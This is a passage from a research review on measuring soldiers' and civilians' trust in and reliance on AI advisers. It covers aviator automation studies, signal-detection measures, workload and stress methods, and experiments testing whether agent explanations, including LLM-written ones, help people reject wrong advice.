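*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared trait trust, stated trust and behaviour in the same people. The participants were 17 Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, an aviator used a joystick and mouse to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor a system, all at the same time.

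The aviators could delegate any of these jobs to automation unprompted, or comply with a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. Reliance was measured as how long the automation was on. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. The aviators answered a trait questionnaire at the start and the Jian checklist after every trial.

Aviators with higher trait trust also reported more trust after the trials, although the result was barely statistically significant (p = .047). Neither score predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable.

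Whether they delegated depended much more on the task. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone cannot predict how aviators will use automation. Their conclusion fits Lee and See's distinction between attitudes and actions, but the study is too small to show that trust and behaviour are unrelated. With one trait score from each of 17 people, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The checklist also covered the automation in general, while the aviators decided whether to use it for each job.

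The aviators were not necessarily wrong to use 70 and 90 per cent reliable automation equally. A busy aviator may do better to hand a job to mediocre automation than to neglect it, and scores rose by about one point for each 10 per cent increase in automation use. But the study measured reliance by how long the automation was on, which doesn't show whether the aviators caught its errors or whether their reliance was appropriate.

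### Separating discrimination from willingness to follow

In *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, a survey of research on trust calibration, Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) treat calibration as a decision to accept or reject each piece of advice. They note that an agent's being right in 99 per cent of its tests doesn't show whether it is right in the current case. A measure of appropriate reliance should therefore assess how well a person tells right advice from wrong separately from her general tendency to follow advice.

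Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s partly to describe radar operators, uses two numbers to describe how an operator responds to advice. It assumes that each piece of advice gives her an impression of how sound it is, and that she follows the advice if that impression is above some cut-off. Correct advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the impressions overlap. One number measures how well she tells correct advice from wrong advice, and the other measures where her cut-off lies.

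Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes on the operator and the average impression that wrong advice makes. Response bias, written c, shows where the operator sets the cut-off for following advice. A c of zero puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, and a negative c means that the operator leans towards following.

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

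c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0, and 90 per cent lies to the left of 1.28, so z(0.90) = 1.28.

The operator in the earlier example followed 90 per cent of the agent's right advice and 50 per cent of its wrong advice, so her d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The table compares her with two operators who receive explanations.

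| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 50% | 82 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Explanation that reassures | 95% | 65% | 83 | 1.26 | −1.02 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 25% | 87 | 1.96 | −0.30 |

The reassuring explanation adds one correct decision but barely changes d′. The operator follows more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and is no better at telling them apart. Her accuracy rises slightly because four-fifths of the advice is correct, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might call the explanation a success. With a d′ of 1.28, she could make at most about 83 correct decisions, however willing she was to follow advice. The explanation that exposes errors improves her discrimination, which takes her past that limit.

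The reassured operator follows four more correct recommendations and three more wrong ones, but the wrong ones may matter more if they lead to strikes on farm lorries.

These figures need a lot of data. The agent in the example gives wrong advice only 20 times, so the operator's 50 per cent represents just ten decisions. The margin of error puts her d′ between about 0.6 and 1.9, so 100 decisions from one person could not reliably distinguish any of the rows in the table. Researchers can pool data from many people or make the agent err more often, but people who see frequent errors may become warier than they would be with a real agent that is right 95 times in 100.

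The calculation also needs yes-or-no advice and a known right answer. A drafted logistics plan may not fit, because it can be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures of reliance for it.

### Willingness to delegate

Some military decisions have no agreed right answer, even after the event. When DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced its In the Moment programme, it said this was why ordinary methods of evaluating AI would not work. The programme deals mainly with battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. Its manager, Turek (2024), defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This is closer to reliance than to the attitude Lee and See describe.

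In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants worked through scenarios that revealed their priorities, such as how far they favoured patients from their own unit or patients who were not to blame for the incident. They then saw decisions by several AI agents. One was tuned to priorities close to their own, one was tuned to very different priorities, and a baseline agent was not tuned to either. Participants rated their trust in each agent and chose which they would rather delegate to.

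Participants trusted an agent more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.22 to 0.23) and accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. When they had to choose, they preferred the closely matched agent to the baseline 85 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because a forced choice records slight and strong preferences in the same way. The choice also doesn't show that a medic would hand a real patient to either agent.

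The programme's measure rewards similarity between the person and the agent. A medic who favours casualties from his own unit over others in greater need may willingly delegate to an agent that does the same, and this would count as a success.

British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025, described in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK defence laboratory. They decided whether they would delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this kept prejudice for or against machines out of their answers, but it meant the trial measured trust in a set of decisions rather than trust in an AI. It did not test whether the medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, the programme's second phase extends the work to cybersecurity.

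### Testing understanding and situation awareness

The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand the agent, but their answers are unreliable. In 2002, psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and lowered their ratings after trying to explain how they worked. A fluent explanation from an agent could produce the same false confidence.

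Predicting what the agent will do is a harder test of understanding. A researcher could show the convoy captain 20 new situations, ask which route the agent will propose in each, and compare his answers with what the agent does. His score should be judged against a baseline. If the agent takes the shortest road 14 times out of 20, a captain who always guesses the shortest road will score 70 per cent without knowing how bridges affect the agent's choice. The test should therefore include many cases where the agent does something unusual or makes a mistake, since those are the ones he needs to foresee.

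Researchers can also ask questions with known answers, such as "Does the agent take the road surface into account?" The answers show which part of a person's mental model is wrong. But a captain may answer correctly in a classroom and still fail to think of the road surface when it starts to rain. Some experimenters also give people both sound and faulty explanations to see whether they can tell the difference.

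Researchers often measure situation awareness with a method that Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. They freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then score the answers against the simulator's record of the true state. In a simulation of the *Vincennes* battle, freezing the action at 06:53 and asking whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have revealed the crew's mistake immediately.

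Freezing the task to ask questions interrupts the work, and people who understood the situation may forget the details once the screen goes blank. They also learn from repeated questions what to watch, so a crew that has been asked about altitude will look at it. An alternative is to leave the displays on and time the answers, on the theory that people who are aware of the situation answer faster, but this adds a task at the busiest moment. Neither method suits live exercises well, partly because a moving convoy can't be frozen.

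An operator can also score well on a test of situation awareness without knowing the agent's condition. For example, they may know where every vehicle is but not that the agent has lost its link to a distant computer. Some of the questions therefore have to be about the agent.

### Workload

The NASA Task Load Index, which dates from the 1980s, is the standard questionnaire for workload. After a task, people rate six things:

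- mental demand
- physical demand
- time pressure
- effort
- frustration
- how well they think they performed

Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes weighting them by how much each person says they mattered. The average can hide the reason for a score. Two soldiers might both score 60, one because he had to hurry and the other because the software frustrated him, and only the first would benefit from a shorter explanation.

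The index can also mix workload with performance. In one of the four F-16 missions, participants who reported more workload identified targets less accurately (r = −0.45), which Scielzo and Lin take as partial support for the idea that workload harms performance. But one of the index's six ratings is about performance, and participants had received reports on their hits and misses, so the correlation may partly reflect their knowledge of how well they had done.

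Ranes and colleagues instead had their aviators move a slider several times during each trial. This catches changes within a few minutes but adds another small task. The aviators' ratings were no lower when they used more automation, even though their scores improved. The researchers suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it worked.

### Measuring stress and causing it

Bodily measures of stress don't depend on what people are willing to admit. The heart tends to beat faster under stress, and the intervals between beats become more regular. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better within a few seconds of a stressful event. The hormone cortisol, which researchers usually measure in saliva, peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the event begins. A cortisol sample can therefore show that an exercise was stressful, but not which decision caused the stress. Cortisol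 also falls over the day, so a group tested in the morning is hard to compare with one tested in the afternoon.

Heart rate and skin conductance are not specific to stress. A soldier's heart rate also rises when she climbs a hill, and her skin conducts electricity better on a hot day. Ranes and colleagues left bodily measures of trust out of their study because the available ones track arousal, which is a better indicator of stress than of trust.

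The F-16 study shows how easily such data can mislead. Its wrist sensors lost many readings, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal, and only the pilots' heart data were usable. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rates within 30 seconds of a report on a target with heart rates at other times. The difference was statistically significant, and they describe it as a preliminary link between heart rate and trust. But it was less than a tenth of the ordinary variation between readings, and it could also reflect surprise, relief or whatever the pilots were doing with the aircraft at the time.

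Causing realistic stress is harder than detecting it. Researchers use mock interviews, ice-cold water, loud noise, mild electric shocks, lost sleep and tight deadlines, but none of these makes people believe that they might die. In experiments published in 1962, Mitchell Berkun and colleagues at the US Army convinced recruits aboard a plane that it was about to crash-land, then had them fill in complicated forms to measure how well they could think while afraid of dying. An ethics board would almost certainly refuse such an experiment today.

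Researchers must now tell volunteers about the risks and let them leave, so participants know they can stop the stress, which soldiers under fire cannot do. Soldiers need extra protection because they may feel unable to refuse a study their commander supports.

Controls that make measurements cleaner can also make a study less like combat. Ranes and colleagues excluded anyone who had drunk coffee in the previous 16 hours, partly to reduce variation in bodily measures, but this rule would have excluded most tired soldiers in the field.

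### The Pentagon's centre for measuring trust

In 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). No established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI existed at the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

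In the centre's *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues (2025) advise developers on preparing the data behind an AI system. Better data preparation can make an agent more trustworthy, but it can't show whether soldiers trust the agent too much or too little.

An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey studied soldiers' trust in armed drones and four-legged robots. It collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live fire, as Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. They argue that existing questionnaires are too general for weapons in battle, and that researchers tested them mainly on civilians or on young service members with little operational experience.

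The laboratory wrote a new questionnaire, with help from experienced soldiers at West Point, that compares an AI agent with a "battle buddy". It covers tasks where mistakes can get people killed, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding fire on friendly troops.

The researchers then checked the questionnaire with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. If the questions measured trust, each group should have matched a recognizable part of trust. Three of the four roughly did, covering whether the device follows the plan, whether it is dangerous and how it compares with a soldier. In the fourth, positively worded questions about trust ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and that some questions were confusing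 or asked two things at once. The three events analyzed involved only 67 soldiers, which is few for this method, so the groups may not be stable.

The laboratory also relied on recordings. Its researchers spent a month with soldiers, from before their training on new equipment until after mock battles. They attached cameras to operators' uniforms and audio recorders to commanders. Recordings can capture what a questionnaire misses, such as an operator telling a friend that he never believes the drone's battery reading. But researchers may disagree about which remarks and gestures count as trust. The laboratory was still processing the footage when it described the project in 2025.

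### Students, soldiers, simulators and exercises

The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had an average of 309 participants, and 20 of the experiments used lay people. A study of that size can detect a modest effect that a study of 17 aviators would miss. Students can also substitute fairly well for soldiers when a task depends on abilities that everybody has, such as spotting a shape in a photograph. They are poor substitutes when the task depends on knowing what a launcher looks like or where an enemy would hide one, because an expert can catch errors that a student cannot notice.

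The pilots and novices in the F-16 study are hard to compare directly. The pilots scored higher on trait trust, 3.96 against 3.58 out of 5, but they were also older, with an average age of 50 against 33. The gap in trust may come from age, flying experience or something else.

In a simulator, researchers can give every participant the same error at the same moment and have a record of the right answer. In live exercises, machine failures are unplanned. One of the Army laboratory's live-fire events ended when all three drones had broken, and the armed robot malfunctioned, so only four of six soldiers could finish a round of practice. Those failures gave the soldiers real reasons to lose trust, but the researchers could not repeat them for another group who saw a different explanation on the screen.

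The laboratory partly got around this by building a virtual environment from the terrain of its war game and adding errors that soldiers and machines had made in the earlier events, so researchers can replay real failures.

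## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

The US Army Research Laboratory began experiments on explanations soon after Chen and her colleagues proposed the SAT levels, and universities have since run many more. The results conflict. In one Army experiment, a few words of explanation cut people's acceptance of wrong advice by about two-thirds. In several later experiments, explanations led people to follow more advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

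### A display for a robot in the squad

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested three versions of a display on 45 college students, 15 per version. The students watched a simulated ground robot travel with an infantry squad. The basic version had four icons for the robot's condition, including its battery and communications, which changed from green to yellow or red as that condition worsened. The second version added map zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground threatened the robot, and others where conditions favoured it. The third also showed a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and marked which zones were uncertain.

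Boyce and colleagues repeatedly stopped the simulation to question the students. When asked why the robot's resources had dropped, students with the basic display, which did not contain the answer, scored 31 per cent. Those with the zones scored 86 per cent, and those with both the zones and the forecast scored 79 per cent. The researchers thought the comparison unfair and left the question out of their analysis of all three groups. On four questions that everyone could answer, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent.

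The effect on trust was equally weak. Only the students who saw the zones without the forecast reported more trust at the end of the session than at the start, rising from about 57 to 61 points on a version of the Jian checklist. The overall pattern was barely significant (p = .045), no two groups differed reliably, and a second questionnaire, about trust in robots, showed no such pattern.

Boyce and colleagues conclude that transparent displays could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. Their data support only the narrower claim that people can read the information on a display. The robot never gave the students advice, so the experiment could not test whether they would follow or override bad advice.

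### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) recruited 60 participants through a Florida university, with an average age of 21, to supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles. In each of three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours, two of them wrong, and participants had to decide whether to accept each one. RoboLeader's reason for one detour was "Dense Fog ahead". Participants also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for enemies, read messages from their command and answer questions about the situation.

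Participants who paid attention could catch RoboLeader's wrong suggestions, because the map showed an icon for each hazard on the planned route and command reported by message whether the hazard was real or had cleared. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report it was based on.

| | Right suggestions followed (of 12) | Wrong suggestions followed (of 6) | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
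|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 11.15 | 3.25 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 10.90 | 1.14 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of report | 11.25 | 2.65 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason followed about a third as many wrong suggestions as those who saw none (p = .001), and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. These averages imply that d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2, about as much as it did with the error-exposing explanation in the earlier invented example. This result is the best evidence from any of these experiments that an explanation can improve discrimination.

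The reason itself added little information, since the words "dense fog" mostly repeated a hazard icon that participants could already see on the map. But the words may have put the hazard next to the suggestion at the moment of decision, which would prompt a participant to ask whether command had said anything about fog. Without that prompt, some people stopped checking altogether. Eight of the 60 participants accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight were in the group that saw no reasons.

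Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit. The age was useful in principle, because an old report of fog deserves less weight than a fresh message that the fog has cleared. Wright and colleagues had predicted that a third piece of information would overload people, but the group that saw the age reported no more workload than the group that saw only the reason, and felt less hurried and less frustrated. The researchers instead attribute the result to ambiguity, since "1 hour" appeared after the hazard with no explanation. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that a time stamp makes a message look more thorough to people who don't stop to work out what it means.

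The group that caught the most errors gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability, though its trust rating differed reliably only from the third group's. A developer who chose among the three displays by users' trust ratings would have picked one of the two with which people caught fewer errors.

### When the map did the work

Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment with 60 new participants. The map now showed hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the planned route. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, listing every hazard and how much weight it had given to each.

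This time, reasons made no measurable difference. Participants followed an average of 1.00 wrong suggestion out of six without reasons, 0.90 with them, and 1.50 when the message also included the age of the information. The groups were small, but even allowing for the margin of error, reasons prevented at most about 0.8 wrong acceptances per person, compared with about two in the first experiment.

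The fuller map seems to have helped people reject wrong suggestions, as the agent's reasons did in the first experiment. People without any explanation followed 3.25 wrong suggestions in the first experiment and 1.00 in the second. Wright and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than those within each, but the participants came from the same university and used the same simulator. If the comparison holds, a convoy captain might gain as much from seeing the hazards on both roads as from reading why the agent prefers one, because he could compare the roads himself.

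A smaller finding from the second experiment was that people with less working memory followed more wrong suggestions, which suggests they might need help with the longer messages. Stress impairs working memory, so a soldier under fire may resemble those participants more than the average student does.

Neither experiment tested haste. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they had decided.

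### Choosing among uncrewed vehicles

Two experiments for IMPACT, a Pentagon project on controlling many uncrewed vehicles at once, used a mixed fleet instead of one convoy. The agent recommended one of two plans, and the operator chose between them. In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues found that 30 participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones when the display added the agent's reasoning and projections. In 2020 Kimberly Stowers and colleagues also had the agent state what it was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which describes a later experiment from the University of Western Australia, both teams found that people used the advice more accurately without deciding more slowly or reporting a heavier workload.

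The Australian researchers used a similar task and got a less favourable result. They had 131 undergraduates choose the better of two vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had to weigh how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. A software adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to decide, and learned after each mission whether they and the adviser had been right.

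For half of the missions, the display showed little more than how important the adviser rated each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, which conditions it had included, and how much it had added or subtracted for each condition. When the adviser was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. A student could find the mistake by comparing the detailed display with the map.

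With the detailed display, the students accepted more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, felt less workload and trusted the adviser more. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose, and so did their bias towards agreeing.

People can become better at telling good advice from bad without rejecting any more of the bad. Suppose a student follows 80 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.1. If she only became more willing to follow advice, her d′ would stay the same, and by the time she followed 90 per cent of the right advice she would also follow 57 per cent of the wrong. With the detailed display, she follows 90 per cent of the right advice and still only 40 per cent of the wrong, for a d′ of 1.5. Her better discrimination offsets the extra wrong advice she would otherwise have followed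 by being more willing to agree.

If the drone operator improved in this way, she would pass on more real launchers and just as many farm lorries. But if her instructors persuaded her to be as demanding as before, so that she again followed 80 per cent of the right advice, then with her new d′ she would follow only 24 per cent of the wrong advice, down from 40 per cent. The Australian experiment did not test whether training can shift people in this way, though that would be a natural next step.

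Other results for this kind of task are mixed. The Australian researchers report that two of their group's earlier experiments also found a stronger bias towards agreement when displays were more detailed. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from correct advice.

### Telling people how reliable the agent is

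An older, simpler approach is to tell people how often the agent is right, without explaining anything. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulated battle. An aid, modelled on devices some armies have developed to prevent friendly fire, sent a signal to each figure. A friendly soldier's working transponder would reply. If no reply came, the aid reported "unknown", because the figure could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

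The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those people adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. Their trust in the aid's reports was also related to how much they relied on them. In 2011 Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying reliability and found that the format affected how appropriately people relied on the aid.

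Reliability information of this kind shifts the threshold at which a soldier follows advice. It can help him judge how suspicious to be of silence in general, but it can't help him determine whether a particular silent figure is a friend.

A confidence figure for each piece of advice is more promising because it changes from case to case, but in a good test, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that students who saw this information did no better overall than those who did not. About half of the students saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, and they had learned beforehand that these words meant 90 and 60 per cent.

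The students did respond to the adviser's confidence. When it was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. When it was highly confident, they accepted more of both. The effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers had also hoped that low confidence would make students look harder at the adviser's reasoning, so that the two kinds of information would work better together than apart. They found no sign of this.

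Even accurate confidence figures may improve decisions only slightly. Suppose an operator has the d′ of 1.28 from the earlier example, and her agent is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its advice and 60 per cent on the rest. If she cannot tell the two halves apart and sets the best single cut-off, she will make about 80 correct decisions in 100. If she knows which half each piece of advice belongs to and sets the best cut-off for each, she will make about 83. Real people do not set their cut-offs perfectly, so the gain would be even smaller, and an experiment could easily miss it.

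Confidence information is more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid to decide how to respond to ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89 per cent of the time when it reported high confidence but only 25 per cent when it reported low confidence. Pilots who saw its confidence change from case to case were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many in the first group disagreed with every low-confidence recommendation. That policy suited this aid but would work badly with the Australian adviser, whose low-confidence advice was right more often than not.

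The 87 per cent beside the truck therefore helps the operator mainly if the scores for other trucks are accurate and differ widely from it. If nearly every identification she sees has a score between 80 and 90 per cent, the number gives her almost nothing to act on.

### Explanations that mostly raise agreement

Two experiments from 2026 tested explanations written by language models. Both used civilians and civilian tasks.

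Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings, each with photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants saw a short written explanation with the advice.

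Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The d′ calculated from these averages was about 0.3 in both groups, so people could barely tell good advice from bad with or without an explanation.

Their decisions still became slightly more accurate. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, but people with the plainest display made the right decision only 62 per cent of the time, so almost anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have helped. Across the whole experiment, participants who overrode the AI introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one. Mishra and colleagues count the gain as more appropriate reliance because they define appropriate reliance as making the correct final decision,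 but they add that it should not be read as people getting better at telling the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice.

The experiment also tested whether people do better when they can see the separate verdicts of an AI's parts. Beside the overall advice, some participants saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts agree still made people follow the advice more, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Overall, showing the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent.

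The car buyers found agreement persuasive even when it carried no information. A commander may make the same mistake when comparing several AIs, as Hill and Blair propose.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written to be more or less persuasive. The lead author works at the Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were members of the public who took part online. They were given facts about a person and had to predict whether that person earned more than a certain income or, for students, would pass a class. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its own prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The others also saw a neutral explanation, a mildly persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one.

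The explanations did not change accuracy. People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and mild persuasion had a similar but less certain effect. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. It did slow their decisions, even though timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

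Marusich and colleagues found that people's rate of following the AI had risen at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy. But it explains how people could follow a usually correct AI more often without benefiting.

The table lists the four main results, each comparing people who saw little or none of the agent's reasoning with people who saw more.

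| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy, first experiment (Wright and colleagues) | 93% → 91% | 54% → 19% |
| Uncrewed vehicles (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*) | Rose | No clear change |
| Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Income and class results (Marusich and colleagues) | Rose | Rose at least as much |

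The last two rows, along with much earlier work, support the view that explanations mainly raise agreement. A meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's decisions, but that adding explanations had no measurable further effect. The convoy result and the rise in d′ among the Australian students are evidence in favor of explanations. Researchers disagree partly because some report accuracy and others report discrimination. The convoy result in the first row stands out when acceptance of right advice is separated from acceptance of wrong advice, so it would be useful to know how that experiment differed from the others.

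### What DARPA's programme added

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded work on many kinds of explanation. Its user studies tested whether explanations give people a better mental model of an AI system, and whether a better mental model leads to better decisions.

A better mental model of an AI agent does not guarantee better predictions of its actions, as an experiment at Oregon State University showed. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people watch an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw a map of what the agent was paying attention to, some saw bars for the rewards it expected from each possible action, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both had a significantly better mental model than those who saw neither. But the combination was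 hard to take in, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next move worse than everyone else.

CAMEL, a project led by Charles River Analytics, tried to explain trained systems in terms of cause and effect. In 2021, researchers at the company reported on an interface that showed users how well a game-playing agent could cope with its current situation and similar ones, along with a written summary. Users who saw the interface trusted and accepted the agent more than those who did not, but this does not show that they had learned when to doubt the agent.

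In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers and their colleagues reported that users generally preferred systems that gave explanations. They also concluded that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting them can cancel the benefit. They found explanations most helpful when the AI was wrong or faced an unusual case, but a soldier doesn't know beforehand which cases those are.

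### Why the results differ

A convoy supervisor who read "dense fog" could check that fact against a message command had already sent, which settled it, whereas a car buyer who read that the mileage justified the price had to judge an argument without any such message. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research, which similarly found that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. They also cite an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation, which readers can spot without knowing the right answer, made people less likely to rely on wrong answers in particular.

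Explanations also have to be quick and easy to check. The Australian display exposed every mistake the adviser made, but students had to compare several symbols and numbers in the graphs with those on the map to find one. Even then, they could not be sure that the advice was wrong, because in 10 per cent of the cases where the adviser was right, it had also made a mistake that did not make its advice wrong. The researchers included these cases so that students could not simply reject the advice whenever they saw an error. This makes the task more realistic, but it also makes checking less useful. A drone operator might face the same problem if the agent correctly identified a truck as a launcher but highlighted a shadow on it as a tube.

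People also need information or knowledge that the AI lacks. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, the supervisors in the first convoy experiment made the right decision 78 per cent of the time, although RoboLeader was right only 67 per cent of the time. They could beat it because they had messages from command that it had failed to take into account. The car buyers had the same photographs and specifications as the AI, which made better judgements from them. An explanation couldn't give the buyers the knowledge of cars they needed to catch its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, too, people and the AI had the same facts, and only about 30 per cent of those who saw just a prediction did better than the AI.

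If this is right, explanations should help a soldier most when she has a source the agent lacks, such as a radio report or a view of the road, and least when she and the agent have only the same blurred picture. No experiment here tested this directly, and comparing the convoy study with the car study can't isolate the effect because they differ in many other ways.

Explanations can fail to help when a task is too easy or too hard. If people can do the task easily without help, as they nearly could with the fuller map in the second convoy experiment, an explanation has few errors left to prevent. If the task is too hard for them, as pricing cars seems to have been, they can't use the explanation to find errors and can only decide whether it sounds right. The experiments that favour explanations used tasks of intermediate difficulty.

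How often the adviser errs also matters. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2023), Gegoff and colleagues told people before each block of trials how reliable the adviser would be. A detailed display helped people reject wrong advice only when they expected the adviser to be less reliable. The researchers suspect that people who expected good advice did not examine the reasoning closely enough to catch the mistakes.

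It is risky to apply the convoy result to a more accurate agent. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so its supervisors had good reason to read its explanations. The other experiments used agents that were wrong about a quarter to a third of the time, partly because researchers need enough errors to analyse. An operator whose agent is wrong once in 50 identifications may stop reading its explanations within a week, and then miss the one that could have helped her.

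Nearly all participants were students or members of the public. The Australian researchers point out that studies with experts or more realistic equipment have generally found better performance with more transparent automation. These include studies of soldiers manoeuvring, ships' navigators and nuclear plant operators. But performance can improve because people follow more good advice, so those studies do not necessarily show that experts reject more bad advice. Mishra and colleagues also cite research on medical images in which more detailed output helped less experienced people most, probably because experts had less to learn from it.

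Expertise matters most when checking an explanation takes knowledge that only some people have. If an AI highlights a tube on a truck, a student can judge only whether it looks like a tube, but an experienced imagery analyst can judge whether it is long enough for a rocket. The highlight could therefore make the student more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it is right, while helping the analyst tell when it is wrong.

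## Experiments on time pressure, stress and fatigue

The convoy supervisors made good use of RoboLeader's reasons, but the simulation paused until they had made each decision, which would not happen in a real convoy. Most of the experiments that come closer to combat add time pressure. A few others test people who have gone without sleep or who have to make simulated decisions to kill.

### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

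In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) of the University of Western Australia tested whether a more transparent display protects people against the effects of a short deadline. They used the uncrewed-vehicle task from their group's other work, in which software recommends a vehicle for each mission and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. People had 25 seconds per decision in one condition and 12 in the other.

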